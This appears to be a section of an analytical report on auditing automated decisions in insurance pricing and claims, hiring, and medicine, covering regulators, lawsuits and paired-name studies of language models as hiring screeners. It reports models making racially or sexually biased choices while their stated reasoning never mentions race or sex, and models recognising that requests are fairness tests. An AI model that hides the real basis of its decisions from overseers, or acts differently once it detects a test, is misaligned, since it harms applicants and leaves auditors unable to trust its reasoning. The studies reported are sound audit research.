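New York's Department of Financial Services set out a three-stage assessment for underwriting and pricing in *Insurance Circular Letter No. 7* (2024). The insurer first checks whether its data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is one, the insurer must still look for a less discriminatory way to meet the same business need. The department suggests several statistics for the first stage, including an adverse impact ratio similar to the impact ratio used in hiring.

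The letter says insurers should also be able to explain how the system works and how its variables logically relate to a customer's risk, so statistics alone are not enough. New York therefore combines outcome testing with the older requirement to give reasons. This seems sensible because outcome tests that rely on inferred race are imprecise. But an insurer using a neural network may find it hard to give those reasons honestly.

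In its 2023 model bulletin, the NAIC expects insurers to govern and test their AI systems under a written programme. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that roughly half the states have adopted the bulletin. It is based on existing law, and Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* quotes the NAIC's position that insurance laws apply equally to decisions by humans, algorithms and outside vendors.

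In March 2026, twelve states began using an NAIC questionnaire to examine insurers' AI. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists its four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, which high-risk systems the insurer has and what data those systems use. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* stresses that the questionnaire is not a certification or a new law.

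According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026. This version adds questions about whether a model's validators are independent of its developers and which changes require new validation. But it drops a question that industry groups had opposed, about testing for proxy relationships.

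Examiners may also leave GLMs and other simple models out of the questionnaire if they consider rate filings enough oversight. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work, but it could let discrimination go undetected. A GLM that discriminates through proxy variables can pass a rate review because every input predicts cost, and the examiner may then exclude it from the questionnaire because of that review. Unless the state runs its own outcome test, no one will have tested the model for discrimination.

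In August 2025, the European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management*, which explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA wants insurers to be able to explain results in a way that suits the audience, but it lets them make up for limited explainability with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight, chosen according to risk. Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 EIOPA warned of overlap and inconsistency between the AI Act and existing insurance rules, so EIOPA's proposals may still change how the two fit together.

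### When two tests disagree

All of these regulators want insurers to treat groups fairly, but an insurer can pass one fairness test by failing another. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and each pays an average premium of $1,000. Claims average $700 for A and $600 for B. The table compares this with a second plan, in which the insurer collects the same total but sets premiums in proportion to claims.

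| | Equal premiums | Premiums in proportion to claims |
|---|---|---|
| A's average premium | $1,000 | $1,077 |
| B's average premium | $1,000 | $923 |
| Claims paid per dollar of premium, A | $0.70 | $0.65 |
| Claims paid per dollar of premium, B | $0.60 | $0.65 |
| Do the groups pay the same? | Yes | No, A pays 17 percent more |
| Do they pay the same relative to cost? | No, B pays more | Yes |

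No set of premiums passes both tests unless the two groups have the same average claims. Better data or a more transparent model can't remove the conflict, but expenses can change its size. If each policy also costs $200 to administer, the average costs are $900 and $800, and premiums proportional to cost would be only 12.5 percent higher for A.

The traditional standard of unfair discrimination compares prices with cost, so it favours the second plan. But a regulator reviewing rates might never notice the problem with the first plan, because the review covers whether each input predicts cost, not how protected groups fare overall. And if A and B are racial groups, the insurer can't correct the imbalance by adding race to the model. It would have to find other variables that explain why B's claims are lower.

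Colorado's proposed test would have compared premiums, so the first plan would probably pass it and the second would trigger further testing. But under the statute it also matters whether a negative outcome exceeds what costs explain, so the second plan could still be lawful. Under New York's letter, the second plan would probably fail the first stage, and the insurer could offer the difference in claims as its explanation. The insurer would then have to look for an alternative that kept prices accurate but narrowed the gap. EIOPA's opinion doesn't settle which comparison should take priority.

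A test based on cost also needs a lot of data, because claims vary much more than premiums. If individual claims have a standard deviation of $3,000, the insurer needs about 7,200 customers in each group before a $100 difference in average claims is twice its standard error. The problem is worse for life insurers, because few customers die in the first years of a policy. This is a practical argument for Colorado's comparison of premiums and approvals, which an insurer could run immediately.

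### Refusals of care and the clinician who signs them

Wrongly refusing a claim can delay surgery, a more serious harm than the few hundred dollars a customer may lose to a wrong price. In 2023 the estates of two former policyholders sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that the policyholders' doctors considered necessary. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

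In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The contract claim rests on policy documents that said clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win that claim by showing who made the decisions, without proving how often the algorithm was wrong.

State laws take a similar approach. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and bars AI tools from basing their determinations only on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Colorado now requires a person to be involved in health coverage decisions, including prior authorisations, where an insurer decides whether to cover treatment before the patient gets it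 (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025).

A doctor's signature on a denial is easy to audit but doesn't prove that the doctor considered the case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account and says that the system is simple software for matching codes.

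The new NAIC questionnaire therefore asks about the quality of the review. As Legal 500 describes it, examiners should consider whether reviewers have the expertise to judge the tool and real authority to reverse its decisions, and how often they reverse them. A low reversal rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that the reviewers approve everything. To tell which, an auditor could add test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, as researchers did with radiologists reading mammograms, and count how many the reviewers catch.

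### What successful appeals can and cannot measure

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that the algorithm has a 90 percent error rate, because patients win more than 90 percent of appeals. But they also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 200 of 100,000 patients who were refused coverage appeal and 180 win, then 180 refusals were apparently wrong, 20 were apparently right, and nobody has checked the other 99,800. The share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

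More appeals narrow this range only slightly. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 people appealed 11.7 percent of refused prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people, and won 81.7 percent of those appeals at least in part. Given these figures, anywhere from 9.6 to 97.9 percent of refusals could have been wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the success rate would overstate the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. But many patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sent a missing document, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable given the information available.

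A random sample of refusals avoids most of this guesswork. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had experts review 250 prior authorisation refusals by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. They found that 13 percent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so about one refusal in eight was wrong. That error rate is far below the success rate on appeal. By the rule of three, a kind of error that never appeared among the 250 refusals could still make up 1.2 percent of all refusals.

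The inspector general's figure covers all refusals, whether or not software was involved. To find out whether an algorithm makes wrongful refusals more common, an auditor would need logs of what the algorithm recommended, what the clinician decided and how long the review took. The auditor could then draw random samples of refusals made with and without the algorithm, and have clinicians judge whether each refusal was wrongful without knowing which sample it came from. The comparison would have to allow for differences between the cases, since insurers may send the simplest ones to the software.

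## Hiring: selection rates, paired applications and published bias audits

Audits of hiring software rarely have ground truth, because no record shows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Most compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and American courts have accepted such comparisons as evidence of discrimination since the 1970s.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

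Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate it without intending to, by using a neutral-looking requirement that disproportionately excludes a protected group. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 1991 Congress wrote a three-step procedure for such cases into the statute, which National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) sets out:

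1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact.

None of these steps requires anyone to explain how software computes its scores. Title VII also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, a rule that fits neural networks well.

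Federal agencies have measured the first step since 1978 with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths guideline, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Many people also test whether chance could explain the gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for everyone together, the test statistic is

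z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

By the usual convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant. The table shows how the two measures can disagree.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 200 women | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 20 men, 20 women | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 men, 20,000 women | 10,000 (50%) | 9,800 (49%) | 0.98 | 2.0 |

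The impact ratio does not account for the number of applicants. In the second row, selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, which passes. The z statistic does depend on the number of applicants, and with enough of them even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If a screening tool accepts 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which passes easily, although the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

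Neither measure shows whether the 40 women and 60 men were the best candidates. An employer who chose at random would usually pass both tests. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must, under the Guidelines, carry out a validation study to show that the procedure is job-related. One way to do this is to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work. This is outcome testing with something close to ground truth, but it covers only the people the employer hired and relies on managers' ratings, which may be biased.

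### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish some of these figures. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that last condition only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer who says that the score is one of several equally weighted factors doesn't need an audit.

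A covered employer must have had an independent audit within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the software gives only a score, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer then publishes the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

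The median is a poor cut-off for a competitive job. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. But an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants will interview about 6 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.66.

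Combining several employers' applicants can mislead even more, and the rules often let a vendor's audit do this. For example, a tool might pass 50 percent of 900 women and 70 percent of 100 men at one employer, and 10 percent of 100 women and 14 percent of 900 men at another. At each employer, women pass at 0.71 times the rate of men. In the combined data, however, the tool passes 46 percent of women and about 20 percent of men, because most of the women applied to the less selective employer.

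The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though doing so would risk a lawsuit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether high scorers do the job well. The auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

Early compliance was hard to measure. In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the software was good, or because employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

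In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

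Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but they would still leave out anything the law doesn't require.

### The same application under different names

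Selection rates can differ because the applicants differ. Paired tests avoid this problem, and economists used them on human employers long before they were used on language models. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, which is an impact ratio of 0.67, the same as in the example of the 400 applicants.

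In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to one candidate at a time. A separate comparison varied the candidate's sex. The table shows results for five of the models in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring White candidates or men.

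| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White candidates, and nine of them significantly favoured Black candidates. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed a bias learned from human text, and that OpenAI's training then moved its models towards neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it, and the claim of a reversal depends on a single model from 2023.

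A gap comes entirely from discordant pairs, in which the two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs produces the gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test compares this split with the roughly even one expected by chance. The statistic is (510 − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

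The net gap can hide arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B had 3,643 discordant pairs, meaning it gave different answers to otherwise identical candidates about 15 percent of the time, but most of these differences cancelled out between the groups. They may have little to do with race, since two White names might produce different answers almost as often. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name still has a grievance.

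In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with models that summarise résumés for someone else to judge. They analysed nearly one million summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied subtly, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions unstable without consistently harming one group. They warn that conventional fairness audits might miss such instability. An auditor could detect it by reporting the share of discordant pairs as well as the gap.

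### What happens when the prompt becomes realistic

Earlier experiments suggested that biased decisions could be remedied simply by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that this works in a simple test. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In the simple test, Mistral Small, an openly available model, favoured Black candidates by about 2 percentage points. When the prompt included Meta's details, the gap rose to 11 points, even though the instructions against bias were still there.

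GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

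Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, from Meta's description of itself, and the gaps stayed about the same size. The instructions against bias may contribute, since a model might overcorrect. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction without any such instruction.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or sex changed the decision, and found no mention of either. This is stronger evidence against relying on stated reasons than the experiments with hinted answers, because companies use these models for hiring.

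Karvonen and Marks also compared instructions with a correction inside the model, using four openly available models. They first collected each model's internal activity on invented texts about people of different races and sexes. The difference between two groups' average activity gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race or sex. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a real application, the correction replaces its activity v with

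v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activity lies along the direction. After the change, v·u equals b for every candidate, which is halfway between the groups. The correction applies to both race and sex, at every layer of the network and for every piece of text.

The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly White university such as Emory. Deleting names would not have removed this clue. The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

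This is good evidence that white-box access can help repair a bias. But Karvonen and Marks needed only a better outcome test to find the bias, and they used paired tests to check that the repair had worked. Employers who use a commercial model through an online service can't edit its internal activity, so they would depend on the developer to offer such a correction. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions.

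### Why the studies disagree

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that previous studies used different models, applications, names and questions, so nobody can tell which difference explains their conflicting results. It cites a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when comparing candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries one person at a time.

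To try to isolate the effect of the question, researchers had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency treatment that differed only in the person's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The hiring decisions favoured White applicants over Black applicants by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in favour of White applicants to 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants.

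This doesn't contradict the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because those appeared only with more realistic prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal ones. Neither study tested the newest models with realistic prompts, which is the case that matters most to an employer today. An average over five models can also hide a gap in one of them. Qwen3.5-397B was one of the five, and Gao and colleagues had found that it favoured Black candidates by 1.04 points. If the other four had no gap, a gap of that size would move the average by only 0.2 points.

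Details of the test's design had effects as large as those of race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest effect of race on the same measure, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed White names first could therefore mistake this order effect for racial bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind. The gap almost disappeared once they accounted for the Black and White names in that sample being on different applications.

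Some tests were also too obvious. Given the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. A tie may be the right ranking for identical applications, so these results aren't necessarily evidence of a hidden preference. The models also ranked candidates equal every time when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the applications varied in quality, the models never ranked them all equal, and they identified the request as a fairness test unprompted in only 2 percent of cases.

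Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known disparities in some of the rankings to check whether their method could find them. It reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest, which were about the size of the effects that researchers disagree about. Auditors could usefully do the same, since a finding of no bias means little if the test would have missed a real one.

The safest paired test for an employer uses the same model, prompt and selection threshold that the employer uses for real applicants. An outside auditor can't guess these, so even a purely behavioural test needs some outside-the-box access.

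### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black Morehouse College graduate who is over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says employers using its system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at that time on a weekend.

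The timing of the rejection suggests that a machine made the decision, but not that the decision was biased. A long run of rejections is also weak evidence of bias by itself. If every application had a 2 percent chance of success, about 13 percent of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need selection rates for many applicants, which only Workday and its customers have.

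In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. On 22 June 2026, she rejected most of another attempt to dismiss it. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), she let claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law proceed but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Many plaintiffs don't live in California and didn't apply for jobs there, but lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that California law may still protect them because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the screening tools from its headquarters in the state. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

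Workday denies the allegations, telling ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that employers control their own hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, this would be a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but it doesn't answer a claim of disparate impact. The plaintiffs argue that the software uses proxy variables such as gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill. A Local Law 144 audit wouldn't help either side much with the age and disability claims, because it doesn't have to cover those traits.

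### The federal retreat and the states

While this case has moved forward, the federal government has largely stopped bringing similar ones. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reportedly told its staff to close all disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

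In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion concludes that courts should presume common selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and that an applicant should have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. The opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, and CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* notes that the opinion lacks the legal weight of a court ruling.

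The department mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race, which is a real risk. In the example of the 400 applicants, the employer would need to select 48 women instead of 40 to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. It could find a better selection test, or it could pass over higher-scoring men because they are men, which Title VII forbids. A language model that favours Black candidates could likewise improve an employer's impact ratio while failing every paired test. This risk is a good reason to use both impact ratios and paired tests. It is a weaker reason to presume that a selection procedure is job-related, because then nobody has to check whether the software picks good candidates.

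On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths guideline. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* stresses that disparate impact would remain in Title VII, so applicants could still sue. Employers would then have to defend their selection procedures without the official instructions for doing so.

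Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Neither state requires an independent audit, but California's rules give employers a reason to commission a serious one.

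These state laws may become harder to apply if employers stop recording applicants' demographic data. National Law Review warns that another EEOC proposal, together with the planned end of annual workforce reports, could remove the main federal requirement to collect it. In early December, the White House was still reviewing the rule that would end those reports, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

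Without such data, an auditor would have to guess applicants' race from names and addresses, as Colorado once proposed for life insurers, and wrong guesses can hide a real gap in selection rates. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. With the same error rates as in the insurance example, the measured ratio would be 0.82, and the employer would pass.

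## How the three fields compare, and the duty to explain a single decision

Audits in medicine, insurance and hiring differ partly because practitioners in some fields can learn much more about their mistakes than those in others, and partly because the legal concerns differ. The table describes American practice.

| | Medicine | Insurance | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone establish the correct result? | Often, from a biopsy or later illness | For a price, only across many customers; for a claim, usually, by expert review | Rarely, and only roughly, from the work of people hired |
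| How soon? | Days to years | About a year for car insurance, decades for life insurance, days for a claim | Months or years |
| Does anyone observe the cases not selected? | Many of them, because missed disease often shows itself | Refused claims, if someone samples them; refused customers, hardly ever | Almost never |
| Main legal concern | Harm to patients | Prices that match expected costs; for claims, what the policy covers | Equal treatment |
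| Who tests? | The manufacturer, and sometimes hospitals and researchers | The insurer, with some review by the regulator | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor; researchers |
| With what access? | Full access for the manufacturer; outputs and patient records for a hospital | Rate filings, documents and claims records | Selection records, or black-box access for paired tests |
| What follows a failed test? | The FDA can refuse the device, and a hospital can stop using it | The regulator can reject the price or demand changes | Often nothing automatic, though applicants may sue |

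### What each field can learn about its mistakes

A patient whom a system wrongly clears still has the disease, so many misses show up later, as the interval cancers did in the Swedish screening trial. An expert can reopen the file on a refused insurance claim, but there is almost nothing to check after an applicant is rejected.

An employer could reduce this gap by interviewing a random sample of the people its software rejected. If it interviewed 100 of them and found nobody worth hiring, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the share of good candidates. Among 10,000 rejected applicants, that could still be as many as 300 people. Interviewers also make mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than a biopsy, but it costs far less than a clinical trial. New York City's audit rules don't require anything like it.

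Slow results are a problem in every field, because a vendor may replace a model before anyone knows how well it worked. A life insurer that waited for enough deaths to test its prices would be testing software it had stopped using years earlier. This is probably one reason insurance regulators rely heavily on documents, which they can read before the results arrive.

The legal concern determines what a test result means. Suppose an auditor runs the same paired test on three systems and finds that each treats 60-year-olds differently from 30-year-olds. A doctor would hope to see this in a model that predicts heart disease. A life insurer can defend the difference if older customers cost more. An American employer generally can't reject someone for being 60, even if older employees do cost more, so the auditor would have to report a likely violation in a hiring system.

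### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers all three fields. Its strictest rules apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider (usually the developer) needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

| Field | High-risk uses | Who carries out the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law already requires an outside assessor | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
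| Medicine | Triage of emergency patients | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, and decisions on promotion or dismissal | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

An EU amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the dates from August 2026 and August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the regulation, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates.

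The insurance entry leaves out car and home insurance, and it mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims. A system that sets the price of a health policy is therefore high-risk, but a private insurer's system that refuses to pay for an operation may not be, even though the refusal could do the customer more harm.

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products, and the manufacturer pays it. Under the Act as adopted, the notified body can see a medical system's training and test data and run its own tests if the manufacturer's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters (white-box access), only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

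The EU lets providers of hiring and insurance systems assess themselves. They check their own quality management, technical documents and plans for monitoring the system after sale. New York City requires an outside auditor, but the audit covers much less than the EU assessment, little more than selection rates and impact ratios.

The assessment mostly examines process. Konrad and colleagues describe the Act's main obligations as risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Results also matter, since the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds fixed in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so a provider could choose an easy threshold, meet it and document everything properly. Technical standards may eventually make this harder.

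### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old version would have required companies to assess their systems' impact every year and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops both duties and concentrates on what a company owes a person after a decision goes against them.

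Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in which software's output was a real factor. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request a review by a human, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Corrections don't extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so a job applicant could fix a record that gets her degree wrong but not a prediction that she would be a poor employee.

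The law names health care, insurance and employment, but with its exemptions it applies mainly to employment. It doesn't apply to medical devices under FDA oversight, or to most health providers and health plans except when they act as employers. Insurers covered by Colorado's 2021 insurance law are treated as complying with this one in their insurance business, even though the state hasn't yet adopted the outcome test meant to accompany the 2021 law.

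Colorado's statute sets unusually specific requirements for the human reviewer, who must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the principal factors behind the output, but the company doesn't have to disclose source code or model weights. Colorado has in effect decided that a reviewer can judge a single case without white-box access. That seems right for a hiring decision, where the reviewer can read the application and reach an independent view.

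Colorado adopted detailed AI rules on 19 November 2026. Companies can refuse a review as commercially unreasonable, but they must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that an October draft would have required rejection notices to give the principal reasons for the outcome and any score the employer used. The August draft also called for principal reasons, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concluded that employers couldn't use a tool whose vendor was unable to produce them. A duty to give reasons can therefore restrict the use of opaque systems even if the rule doesn't mention opacity.

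Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it is unclear when that will begin. The AI developer xAI has sued to block the law. Under a court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. In late November, nobody knew whether xAI would ask for one.

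California's privacy rules on automated decisions begin on the same day but cover fewer systems, because they apply only where software decides without real human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California generally requires a company to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. It waives this requirement for software that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Good outcome tests would make it much easier for an employer to show that it qualifies for the waiver.

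### What a group result leaves out for one person

Suppose a hiring tool rejects 1,000 people, and a study establishes that 50 of them would have done the job well. If one of the 1,000 asks why she was rejected, she can learn from the study that the chance of a mistake in her case is 5 percent, if she knows nothing else. If 100 of the rejected applicants, including her, had been out of work recently, and 20 of those 100 were good candidates, the chance is 20 percent. She still can't learn from either figure what the software did with her application.

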